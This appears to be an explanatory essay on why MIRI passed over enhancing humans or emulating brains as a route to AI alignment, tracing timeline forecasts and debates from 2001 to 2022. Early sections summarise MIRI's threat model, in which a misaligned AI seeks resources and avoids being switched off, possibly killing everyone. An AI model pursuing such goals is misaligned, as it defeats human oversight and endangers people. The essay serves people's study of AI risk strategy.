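# Short AGI timelines and MIRI's rejection of human-first routes to alignment

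## MIRI, the alignment problem and the idea of enhancing humans first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked for most of its existence on the alignment problem, which is how to get an artificial intelligence much smarter than people to do what its makers intend, reliably enough to be safe. Around 2020, MIRI's leaders lost faith in their own attempts to solve it. People who worry about AI had for years discussed a fallback, which was to make humans smarter first, or copy human minds onto computers, and let those people solve alignment. MIRI did not turn to it at the time. It may have expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work, to arrive before anyone could produce such people. This explanation is obvious and plausible, but there is less evidence for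 it than one might expect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's history, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute changed course. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next several years on the mathematical foundations of alignment. Nate Soares was its executive director when that work ran into trouble, and he is now its president. Tech Times UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026) that he thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade and has not paid into his retirement account for the last ten years. MIRI now does much less alignment research. MIRI (2025) described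 a communications team and a governance team, both working towards an international halt to the race for superhuman AI.

### Why MIRI expects misaligned AI to kill everyone

*The Problem* (2025), MIRI's short statement of its case, starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and in the board game Go, programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. An AI that can finish long, messy projects has to keep pushing towards an outcome when obstacles come up, which is all MIRI means by saying that it has goals.

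Nobody knows how to choose those goals. Developers train a neural network until its behaviour looks right, but they cannot tell from its internals what goals it has acquired. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them tastes that led them to invent junk food. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around who might switch the AI off or build a competitor. An AI with the wrong goals would therefore threaten people's lives even without hating them, if it were far more capable than they are and indifferent to whether they live.

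MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. That estimate is high even among worried experts. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% over twenty years a reasonable figure to give governments, but has also said he thinks the risk is above 50%.

The case for enhancing humans first depends mostly on how hard MIRI thinks alignment is. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks current methods are nowhere near meeting that standard. But he does not call the problem impossible. He expects that people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that they could probably build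 an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. However, he thinks they get only one try at the first truly dangerous system, and they have limited time, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one can.

Smarter humans might be able to solve alignment if it is possible but too hard for today's researchers in the time they have. Today's researchers might also solve it if they had much more time.

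MIRI's original hope for beating the deadline was a pivotal act, its term for a single action large enough to stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI afterwards. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reached the same conclusion by reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to think, so somebody first has to end the period of acute danger. That would take some powerful technology, and MIRI thought the most likely source was an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed for the job, since any extra ability would also have to be aligned. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected the misreading that MIRI meant to build this AGI itself.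 MIRI wanted to help whoever did build it choose a design that people could understand. By the end of 2020 its leaders no longer saw how to achieve this, and MIRI (2020) announced that the research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed".

### What smarter people or emulations could add

A human-first route reverses the order of work. People become more capable, or human minds run on computers, before anyone tries to build aligned superhuman AI. The proposals fall into three families:

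- emulating brains: scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, so that it thinks and learns as the person did (whole brain emulation, or uploading);
- producing smarter children, by choosing among embryos made by in vitro fertilisation according to their genomes, or by editing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm;
- enhancing living adults, for instance with gene therapy, or with brain-computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a computer.

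The main benefit of emulation is time. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives the example of fifty researchers run as emulations at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would get about 27 years of thinking done per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would work much faster than the rest of the world and could check their work for as long as they liked. In this example, however, a limited AI does the uploading. A human-first version would have to reach the same point without one, which is much harder.

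Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for enhancing humans is about judgement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that today's researchers could think they had solved alignment without that being good evidence that they had. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell knowing how to make gold from feeling that they knew. In most sciences, researchers can find out they were wrong and try again, but in alignment the first serious mistake may leave no chance to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares think people a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

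Yudkowsky and Soares argue against handing the alignment problem to an AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its proposals. They call humans "pre-aligned" because a modestly smarter person still has a human brain and human feelings. Such people would need to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, but they would not have to become superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group like this might grab power, but think the risk is manageable if its members are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work inside a well-designed institution.

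This is a fairly bold conjecture. Einstein is the main example given for the claim that a mind can find the right theory from very little evidence, but he is famous because he turned out to be right. Plenty of equally brilliant people have defended bad theories. Self-deception may fade as intelligence rises past the present human maximum, but nobody has observed a person that intelligent.

The size of the enhancement and who gets it also matter. Arbital counts enhancement as a possible pivotal act if the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. An expensive gain of five IQ points that works unreliably on people who are already very bright does not count, and a gene therapy that raised everybody to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. By this standard, a technology could greatly benefit the average person while doing almost nothing for alignment.

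### The race between two clocks

Suppose a route would work. It still has to work soon enough. Call the route's lead time L: the years from now until it yields people or emulations able to do useful alignment work. Call the years they then need to solve alignment W, and the years until AGI T. The route helps only if

L + W < T.

Both L and W are substantial. For smarter children, L includes growing up and learning the field, so it is roughly two decades even if the biology is ready today. For W, Yudkowsky and Soares, in the same piece, envisage many upgraded researchers working for years or decades. Fast emulations, if somebody can build them, could do that work in much less calendar time than enhanced biological humans.

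T is uncertain, so the useful quantity is the probability that T exceeds L + W. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 25 years and W is 10. AGI must then be more than 35 years away for the route to help. Someone who gives that a 15% chance should give the route at most a 15% chance of helping, even before considering whether the biology works or whether the resulting people would succeed. A pause, meaning an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, raises T without necessarily changing L or W.

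The inequality is a little too strict. In a 2023 comment on *We have to Upgrade*, an essay in favour of enhancement, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, argued that the available enhancements would probably yield little before AGI, and that enhanced humans could not keep up with AI for more than a few weeks or months afterwards. But he thought they might make better decisions at the start, such as aligning the early systems successfully. So a few unusually able people could still help if they arrived late, though much less than under the full plan.

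### Four reasons to say no

Shulman's comment is a clear case of rejecting a route mainly because it is too slow. A person could also reject a route because it would not work, because it would do harm, or because something else looks better. If AGI were further away, the objection about speed would weaken, but the others would not necessarily.

If enhancing humans first is not a feasible route to alignment, a later arrival of AGI would help little, except by giving scientists more years in which they might make it feasible. Biological research may never produce large gains in intelligence, and even if it does, the enhanced people may still not solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate enhancement, call it "very uncertain" whether such a plan would work.

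The worry about harm applies mostly to emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can produce a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Arbital's list of possible existential catastrophes includes a similar scenario, in which a very detailed brain scan exposes the brain's algorithms and somebody quickly uses them to build an unaligned AI. If so, work on emulation would shorten T in the inequality. Having more time to begin with does not remove this objection and arguably strengthens it, since there is more time to lose.

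MIRI may also simply have preferred another plan. In 2017 it favoured building a minimal aligned AGI, though a footnote to its fundraising post that year said that other paths, while less likely to succeed, still deserved some of the world's resources. Timelines were also part of this preference, since MIRI called AGI the most likely way to get a danger-ending technology "sufficiently soon" and expected it to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. Someone who thought AGI was a century away might have ranked the options differently.

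How much of the choice MIRI made between 2020 and 2022 was due to lack of time? Would Yudkowsky and Soares have put their effort into human-first routes if they had expected AGI in, say, 2100?

This is hard to answer from the public record, which contains few explicit rejections. The 2017 forecast that AGI would come first is less direct evidence than it looks, because MIRI did not name the technologies it was comparing with AGI. A reader commenting on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* guessed that emulation and intelligence enhancement were among them and asked for the rest, but the thread shows no answer. A MIRI staff member had already explained there that some of these strategic topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had gone back and forth about how to discuss them.

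MIRI also became more secretive just before the period in question. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) introduced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Soares as writing that most results would stay internal unless MIRI decided otherwise. The policy covered research results, so it does not prove that anyone withheld a memo about embryo selection, but it makes public silence weak evidence about what people said in private. Even *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021 that MIRI later published, is partially redacted, and most of the other speakers are anonymous. MIRI's leaders became far more explicit about human enhancement from 2023, when they endorsed it on condition that AI development stops, but by then they had also changed their minds about what governments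 might be willing to do.

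## Arguments over enhancing humans before building AI, 2001 to 2019

Yudkowsky considered working on human enhancement at the start of his career but chose AI instead. He later explained that he did so mainly because he did not expect enhancement to produce minds beyond the human range in time to affect the development of AI. Lack of time was therefore already an argument well before 2020, but his argument was about which technology would come first, and he put no date on either.

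### Yudkowsky's comparison of the two routes

Yudkowsky (2008) compared enhancing humans with building AI in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter he wrote in 2006. He began with an extreme version of the human-first route, in which somebody scans a person into a computer neuron by neuron and upgrades the copy until it is superintelligent. The computer would need far more power than the brain, because it would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking. The scan would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which could also build a desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains combined. Neuroscientists would already have spent years studying very detailed pictures of neural circuits. To improve the copy, they would also have to know how the brain's high-level functions contribute to intelligence. Yudkowsky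 thought that a society with this much computing power and cognitive science would already have built an AI.

He compared the upload plan to making a 747 by inflating a bird. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but anyone who can scale a bird up to that size must already understand flight well enough to have built the 747.

If he was right, expecting AGI later does not help the case for emulation much. If the tools for upgrading an upload always include the tools for building an AI, then in a world where AGI takes until 2150, upgraded uploads take even longer. In L + W < T, L rises along with T. Only something that held back AI specifically, such as a pause, would change the order, and Yudkowsky had little hope of that. He thought a small group could speed up a good technology, but slowing down a dangerous one would take a large political movement, and halting it would usually take unanimous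 agreement, which he called impossible.

He also doubted that anyone could safely improve a brain, biological or uploaded. Brains did not evolve to be modified, and a small change in neurotransmitter balance can trigger schizophrenia. The further an enhanced person moved from the normal human design, the greater the risk of insanity, and an insane or malicious genius might build a self-improving AI. Modest gains would be safer but would not help much. Caffeine will not make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein, and raising an average person to an IQ of 140 does nothing for alignment if much smarter people are already available.

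His other reasons were about speed. Work on biology would be slow because researchers would have to work around evolution's poor designs. Regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people, and even geniuses need years to learn a field. The first reason is really about difficulty, since the poor designs would slow enhancement by making it hard. Regulation and training would still take time even if the biology were easy.

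Yudkowsky also argued that waiting for enhanced people could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement, while working on alignment in the meantime would do no harm if AI turned out to be far harder. He therefore thought putting off alignment work would help in only a small range of cases. But he was not strongly confident that aligned AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a good enough enhancement technique. He also accepted that successful enhancement would make alignment easier.

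### Wei Dai's case for smarter people first

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote often on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, argued for enhancing humans first in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). He thought there must be a level of intelligence below which people have practically no chance of building an aligned superintelligence. Humans seemed to him barely smart enough to build an unaligned one, and he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks required the same intelligence. In his example, if building aligned AI takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there is little point in trying to build it before enhancing humans.

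Dai proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as capable as John von Neumann, and trying to delay all serious AI work until they had grown up and become researchers. He also mentioned drugs, neurosurgery, and emulating brains and then enhancing them in software. MIRI's leaders would endorse a similar combination of enhancement and delay from 2023.

Dai disputed Yudkowsky's claim that alignment work does no harm. He considered a case in which enhancing humans is about as hard as building unaligned AI, and building aligned AI is much harder than both. Trying to build aligned AI would then take resources from enhancement and leak ideas to careless developers, and the researchers might even build an unaligned AI by accident. This worry led him to mostly stop his own work on decision theory, a branch of mathematics central to MIRI's research, because it seemed to help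 both kinds of AI equally.

Several readers thought enhancement would be too slow. One, guessing how Yudkowsky would reply, said that once humans were smart enough to build unaligned AI, economic and political pressure would lead them to build it within a few decades, and smarter humans might give in to that pressure too. Dai answered that aligned AI would probably be too slow as well, since it is at least as hard to build as unaligned AI and so would be at a disadvantage in a race between the two. Producing smarter people is a separate problem, and might turn out to be easy.

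I think that is a good reply on timing, but it doesn't settle whether greater intelligence would help. Another reader asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would even double the chance that the first AGI was aligned. Dai had none, but he expected such people at least to notice if the attempt was too dangerous and to look for a more indirect approach. Another commenter doubted that they would care, since persuading very smart people to reduce AI risk is also an alignment problem.

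Nobody in this discussion was working to a deadline of a few years. Dai set his horizon at 100 years at most, because he thought somebody would enhance or upload people by then anyway. One commenter suggested that MIRI could form a team to plan for emulated or enhanced alignment researchers. The commenter did not think this was a top priority yet, but thought it would clearly become one in another twenty years, as the technologies came closer. Waiting that long assumes that AGI will not arrive first.

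### Emulation looked safer, but pushing it looked dangerous

People around MIRI were more positive about emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI.

Salamon and Shulman argued for this view in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk Salamon presented at a 2011 conference when both were on MIRI's staff (MIRI, 2014). They argued that emulated people would have roughly human values and could be selected and tested in advance. Emulation would also give researchers more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in developing the atomic bomb. If the leader in an emulation race had a similar lead and ran its researchers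 at a thousand times normal speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years for this work.

Salamon did not think a world of emulations would be stable, because emulated scientists could build AGI faster than ordinary ones and a group of copies of one person might take over. She still thought emulation probably improved the odds. She was least sure whether anyone could make it arrive before AGI. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three would also speed up brain-like AI.

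This worry was decisive at a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit. Salamon wrote the report with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, and readers quoted it in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The most important consideration was "timelines". Participants thought that pushing emulation would make superintelligence arrive sooner, which would lower the chance of a good outcome. This objection did not depend on AGI being close.

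This judgement was tentative, and the report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop had collected expert opinions. Even for the alternative, in which AI built from scratch came first, it estimated only about a 14% chance of a good outcome. Dai asked whether the same argument meant that humanity should not speed up AI either, and the reply was yes.

Yudkowsky apparently held a similar view. In another LessWrong exchange from those years, a commenter said he believed that accurate emulations of particular people would give better odds than other kinds of AI, but that advancing the science would probably produce brain-inspired AI or crude emulations first. The other participant suggested advancing only brain imaging, so that good scans would be ready before anyone could run a crude emulation. The commenter replied that better imaging would help careless projects too, and that waiting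 for accurate emulations would require a developer with an enormous lead and the patience to use it. When asked how hard MIRI and its allies had thought about such questions, the commenter said they had spent a number of person-months, but not person-years.

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that worked closely with MIRI, weighed the same considerations differently and reportedly had a "weak consensus" in favour of emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarised a workshop that the Carboncopies Foundation held in March 2019, with interviews of Jaan Tallinn, Anders Sandberg and Ben Goertzel.

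### Muehlhauser and Bostrom on enhancement

In 2013 Muehlhauser quickly sketched his views on enhancing biological humans, warning that colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of the sketch. He doubted Dai's idea that ordinary smart people could not solve alignment, and thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could do it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against unaligned AI. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality or philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves much above an IQ of about 140, and he knew too many very intelligent people who would welcome an AI that maximised a mathematical measure of complexity. Yudkowsky and Soares's later case for enhancement relies on nearly the opposite expectation.

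He worried most that powerful enhancement would probably spread widely and speed up science and economic growth, because he reluctantly leaned towards thinking alignment had a better chance in a world that grew more slowly. Restricting the technology to alignment researchers would avoid this, but he thought that would be very hard. It might work if the technique also carried, say, a 10% risk of cancer, so that only the most committed people would want it.

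Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, compared the routes at greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *SRG 4*, notes for an online reading group on the book, lists brain emulation, AI, human enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and better organisations as plausible ways to superintelligence, most of which probably lead to machine superintelligence anyway. On this view, a human-first route is a stage on the way to AI, and its value depends on whether it leaves people better prepared for it.

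In the workshop discussion, someone close to MIRI's strategy work replied that much of that work was going into Bostrom's book and that almost none of it had otherwise been published. The book was therefore not a wholly independent check on MIRI's thinking.

According to the same notes, AI experts tended to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century. In the earlier illustration, it takes 25 years to produce able adults and ten more for them to solve alignment. A programme that began in 2014 would therefore have finished in 2049, with roughly even odds of finishing before human-level AI arrived. Somebody who accepted those dates could have rejected enhancement because the biology was not ready, but would have needed a further reason to call it hopelessly late.

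Experts disagreed about whole brain emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents in the group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46% of another group did.

### AI first, as the means to enhanced humans

MIRI's writers also considered reversing the order, so that a limited AI would produce the enhanced humans. Yudkowsky's chapter had earlier suggested this, since he thought it would be easier to build the 747 (the AI) and then have it upgrade the bird (the human brain). In 2011, Salamon and Shulman raised the possibility that developers could use a partly controllable, partial AGI to produce brain emulations, which would then build a more sophisticated AGI.

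Arbital's entry on pivotal acts also puts AI first, with an example in which a limited AI uploads the fast researchers. So MIRI was open to using enhanced or emulated humans to solve the full alignment problem, and hoped that AI would help create them.

This plan avoids the long wait for progress in biology and neuroscience, because the AI does much of the research. But unenhanced humans must first align an AI that is strong enough to upload people and limited enough to be safe. When MIRI lost hope of such an AI around 2020, this path to enhanced humans became less promising.

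### Was MIRI too confident in its own research?

In January 2024, after MIRI's leaders had come to favor enhancing humans first, Dai wrote that the main disagreement from 2011 on had been about MIRI's overconfidence. He had thought MIRI overrated its ability to solve both AI capabilities and alignment quickly. He suspected that it was now making the opposite mistake by being too sure that alignment was hard.

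This fits Dai's 2011 view that people with existing human intelligence were unlikely to build aligned AI, even with unlimited money. His estimate was well below the workshop's 14%. Muehlhauser was also more confident than Dai in what ordinary smart people could do.

It fits the other side's arguments less well. Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years is not quick, and two other arguments required little confidence in MIRI. One commenter agreed with Dai that success before emulation was very unlikely, and expected to have 50 to 80 years, but still favoured working on alignment at once. The commenter reasoned that if the problem was very hard, humanity would probably reach emulation before AGI anyway, and if it was easier than it looked, early work might solve it. After MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, a staff member who supervised its strategy research told a critic that an AI with 120 points of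 safety effort behind it was better than one with 40. He did not expect a successful aligned AI project to have a big lead over its rivals.

Confidence about capabilities is harder to separate from the argument about speed, because someone who thinks a small group could build AGI fairly soon will also think that enhanced children would arrive too late. Dai could call this overconfidence and Yudkowsky could call it a judgement about which technology comes first, but both would be describing much the same belief.

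### Sorting the early reasons

The early objections would respond differently to a later AGI date.

| Kind of reason | Main examples | Effect of expecting AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yudkowsky on regulation, training and slow biology | Much weaker for biological enhancement; little change for emulation if its tools also make AI possible |
| Feasibility | Yudkowsky on modifying brains; Muehlhauser on IQ and philosophical skill | Weaker only if the extra years bring better science |
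| Harm | The 2011 workshop on emulation; Muehlhauser on economic growth | Little direct change |
| Confidence in MIRI's research | Dai's account of the dispute; the hope for a limited aligned AI | Could grow, since researchers would have longer to succeed |

Yudkowsky gave speed as his main reason for working on AI, while the workshop on emulation was mainly concerned about harm. MIRI's leaders' confidence in its own research collapsed around 2020, but they did not publicly turn to human-first routes until 2023, so that confidence cannot have been the only thing holding them back. The most obvious other reason is that they had come to expect AGI much sooner.

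## What MIRI said about AGI dates and human enhancement, 2020 to 2022

By 2021 Yudkowsky expected AGI fairly soon, but he avoided saying when. In his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that people almost never date a new invention correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extend the trend in computing power, but they know too little about the other two factors to predict the date.

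He also thought that naming years did harm, and that any probabilities he wrote down might be worse than his intuitions. But he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution "whose median seems to fall well before 2050". One reader later took this to mean about 2040, which is a reasonable guess.

### When MIRI expected AGI

In 2017 Yudkowsky also made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. He took $100 and promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is weak evidence that he expected doom by 2030, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Doubling the money over 13 years is about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone happy to borrow at that rate could take the bet without believing in the danger.

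Soares was more willing to give numbers. In a note that opens the published version of Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat about AGI, he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. He thought the gap between the AI of 1970 and the AI of 2021 was plausibly larger than the gap that remained. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images or play Go, and computers could now do both. He considered the obstacles people still named vague. He knew of no project on the brink of AGI, but would not have been very shocked to hear of one. He thought such news might come in two years, or in 10 or 20.

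If the risk were the same every year, 85% by 2070 would imply a median of about 2039. Soares did not say the risk was constant, so this only shows that his number is compatible with the usual reading of Yudkowsky's.

The best-known forecast of the time was somewhat later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report in September 2020 with a median of about 2052. She was forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so her date is not strictly a date for AGI. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Yudkowsky's essay attacked that method, and Soares called its results "pretty conservative". Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were closer than a reader of the argument might expect. Cotra gave roughly a 25% chance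 by 2040, and Yudkowsky gave 50% if 2040 was his median.

Nobody seems to have published a poll of MIRI's staff from these years. The nearest one is from the fall of 2023, when the median answer was nine years until AGI, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out by then and shortened many people's timelines, so MIRI's staff may well have given later dates in 2021.

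These dates make enhancement a poor bet, but they do not rule it out. A child born in 2022 turns 20 in 2042, before doing any research. If the median date for AGI is 2040, the chance that it has not arrived by 2042 is a bit less than even. In the remaining 15% of Soares's forecast, a generation would have time to grow up and work for almost three decades. MIRI's leaders thought every other plan had terrible odds too, so poor odds alone do not explain why they ignored this one.

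### The deadline in the 2020 update

MIRI's December 2020 update is the clearest evidence that time pressure affected its choice of projects. In it, MIRI explained why it was giving up on its main research programme. Since 2017 it had been looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a neural network step by step until it performs well. Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given when AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. He argued that the field was "working under a deadline", so it was better to drop slow work and try something that might affect the first AGI systems.

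Human enhancement would fail that test, because if three years of disappointing progress were too slow, a project that spends its first two decades waiting for children to grow up is far too slow. This is an inference, since the update does not mention enhancement or emulation. MIRI listed three possible strategies, all for alignment research: housing many different approaches, committing to one new approach, or carrying over ideas from the old research. The only proposal for making researchers more productive was to move them out of Berkeley, since many had found that living and working together in the countryside during the pandemic helped.

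The update was written for donors and may not list everything MIRI's leaders considered. MIRI was also a small organisation of mathematicians and programmers that expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Even if it had thought embryo selection was the world's best hope, it might reasonably have left the work to geneticists. That would explain why MIRI did not start an embryo selection programme, but not why its leaders did not publicly urge others to start one.

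In 2022 a MIRI staff member gave a similar account of the decision in a forum comment. He wrote that the old projects were still producing results, but that Soares and Yudkowsky thought progress was too slow given how soon they expected AGI. He added that neither of them had checked his comment. He still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do, preferably with hundreds of people trying hundreds of different ideas, and he did not propose making those people smarter.

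### What would a delay be for?

Yudkowsky's chat with an invited group in September 2021 would have been a natural place to discuss enhancement. Someone asked him how he would reassign the researchers present if he were their dictator. He replied that he didn't know, because the situation looked incredibly grim and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the best they could do was prepare to take advantage of a "miracle", meaning some way his understanding of the problem turned out to be wrong.

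He had a few ideas for machine learning experiments and wanted to try them with a handful of trusted people who would not publish the results. Nobody in the chat proposed brain emulation or human enhancement as a plan.

In the first of two answers related to this subject, Yudkowsky responded to a participant who suggested designing nanotechnology "the hard way", without AI, and then using AI to speed up only the steps that people knew how to check. He said that China would end the world with code stolen from DeepMind when the slow method still needed 50 years of normal research. He compared the slow method to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car.

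This is close to Yudkowsky's 2006 argument that building a 747 is easier than inflating a bird. Again he compared the speed of two technologies without giving a date for either. If the safe method always takes 50 years longer than the reckless one, it makes no difference whether AGI is 10 years away or 60. But he was talking about nanotechnology, and an embryo selection programme would not need to be nearly as advanced as AGI.

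A participant also asked whether campaigners could frighten the public enough to make all AI projects difficult. Yudkowsky replied that this might gain three months or two years while losing a tremendous amount of goodwill, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

Supporters of enhancement want the delay so that smarter researchers can be raised and trained, but it would have to last for decades. A two-year delay would do almost nothing for a human-first route, and Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could get more than that before the technology reached somebody reckless, whether at Facebook, in an intelligence agency or at home.

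When a participant pointed out that this sounded like a failure of coordination, he replied that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computer industry and kept its only powerful computers in one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. He called the problem "technical" because he had already ruled out a worldwide halt.

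I think this explains more than his views on dates do. If nobody can stop AI, all the slow routes will fail, however good their biology is. A 50-year halt would make even a short timeline matter much less. MIRI's leaders came to support such a halt after 2022, and endorsed human enhancement along with it.

Yudkowsky did value having more time before AGI. He complained in the same chat that AI researchers were using up "the remaining timeline" by publishing their discoveries to gain status and higher salaries. He wanted DeepMind to let its staff keep results secret without hurting their careers, so that if somebody found a way to align AI, there would still be time to use it. He objected to sacrificing a lot for a short delay without a plan for using it.

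Genetic modification came up only as an example of public fear. A participant guessed that public opposition had slowed research on modifying humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public's reaction had not been at all precise, and that it had driven the science into other countries and ruled out any "good" forms of human genetic modification under any circumstances. This suggests he thought good forms existed and that politics stood in the way. He did not call them infeasible or too late, but his point was how badly public fear can go wrong, so he had no particular reason to bring up either.

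### The dialogues with Ngo

The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* are a much longer record, at nearly 200,000 words. In these online chats, Yudkowsky and Soares argued with researchers from other organisations, including Cotra, Shulman and Paul Christiano, who ran a small alignment group. With that much text, a stray remark about enhancement would not be surprising. The two exchanges with Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, contain several remarks that are relevant to why MIRI might have passed over human-first routes.

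In the earlier discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky talked about pivotal acts, which Yudkowsky thought required an AI much smarter than humans. He said that if people could carry one out by themselves, they could start at once, but "no such human-doable act apparently exists". He did not say whether he had considered acts that enhanced humans could do. He expected AI to go from roughly human level to being able to destroy the world in less than five years, and would not have been surprised if the world ended before self-driving cars reached the mass market.

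He also told Ngo that much of his concern was about what would happen first, not what was possible in principle. That is a good reason to ignore a technology that works but arrives late. But it applies equally to every slow plan, so we can learn little from it about his view of enhancement in particular.

The later exchange has better evidence on whether Yudkowsky thought enhancement was feasible. In a discussion with Ngo comparing AI with nuclear weapons, he insisted that he was not a pessimist by temperament and said he tended to be more optimistic than the average person about "everything in transhumanism outside of AGI". Transhumanism is the project of improving human beings through technology, so this presumably includes enhancement. His remark makes it less likely that he ignored enhancement because he thought it could never work. But he gave no dates, and he could have been optimistic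 about enhancement while expecting it to take 80 years.

Yudkowsky also thought scientific progress depended heavily on intelligence. Ngo asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said it was not obvious that such a civilisation would get much further than humanity has, and that he would have no right to be surprised if it never built AGI. Ngo thought it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were so close to the minimum intelligence needed. Yudkowsky replied that this was to be expected, because if less intelligence were enough, people would have developed science and the internet when they were less intelligent.

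This resembles Dai's 2011 claim that humans are barely smart enough to build even an unaligned AI. If losing 30 points might stop science, gaining 30 might greatly help it, perhaps including alignment research. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in the exchange.

Ngo was more hopeful about slowing AI down. He said that someone in the 1930s might have predicted that people would be building nuclear bombs in their back yards within 30 years of the first one, and that he could not have refuted this prediction at the time. But governments controlled nuclear weapons fairly well, and he thought the United States and China could also put a lot of pressure on other countries over AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI differs from nuclear bombs because it is like a machine that produces more gold as its owner turns up a dial, until at some unmarked point it sets the atmosphere on fire. He said governments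 would always be tempted to turn the dial a little further.

He conceded that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for seven years, while better software cut the hardware it needed by a factor of 44, if AGI were more like a nuclear weapon, with clearly labelled dangers and no temptation to turn it up, and if governments controlled all the specialised chips. He worried that a new method might eventually force them to control individual graphics chips as well. Even under these generous assumptions, a child born at the start of the lock would still be in primary school when it ended.

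Yudkowsky, Soares and three of the other participants then took questions from readers, as MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, the session's record on LessWrong, a reader starting a doctorate in computer science asked Yudkowsky how to make a difference. Yudkowsky replied that he had no advice at the moment, because it wasn't clear what made a difference any more.

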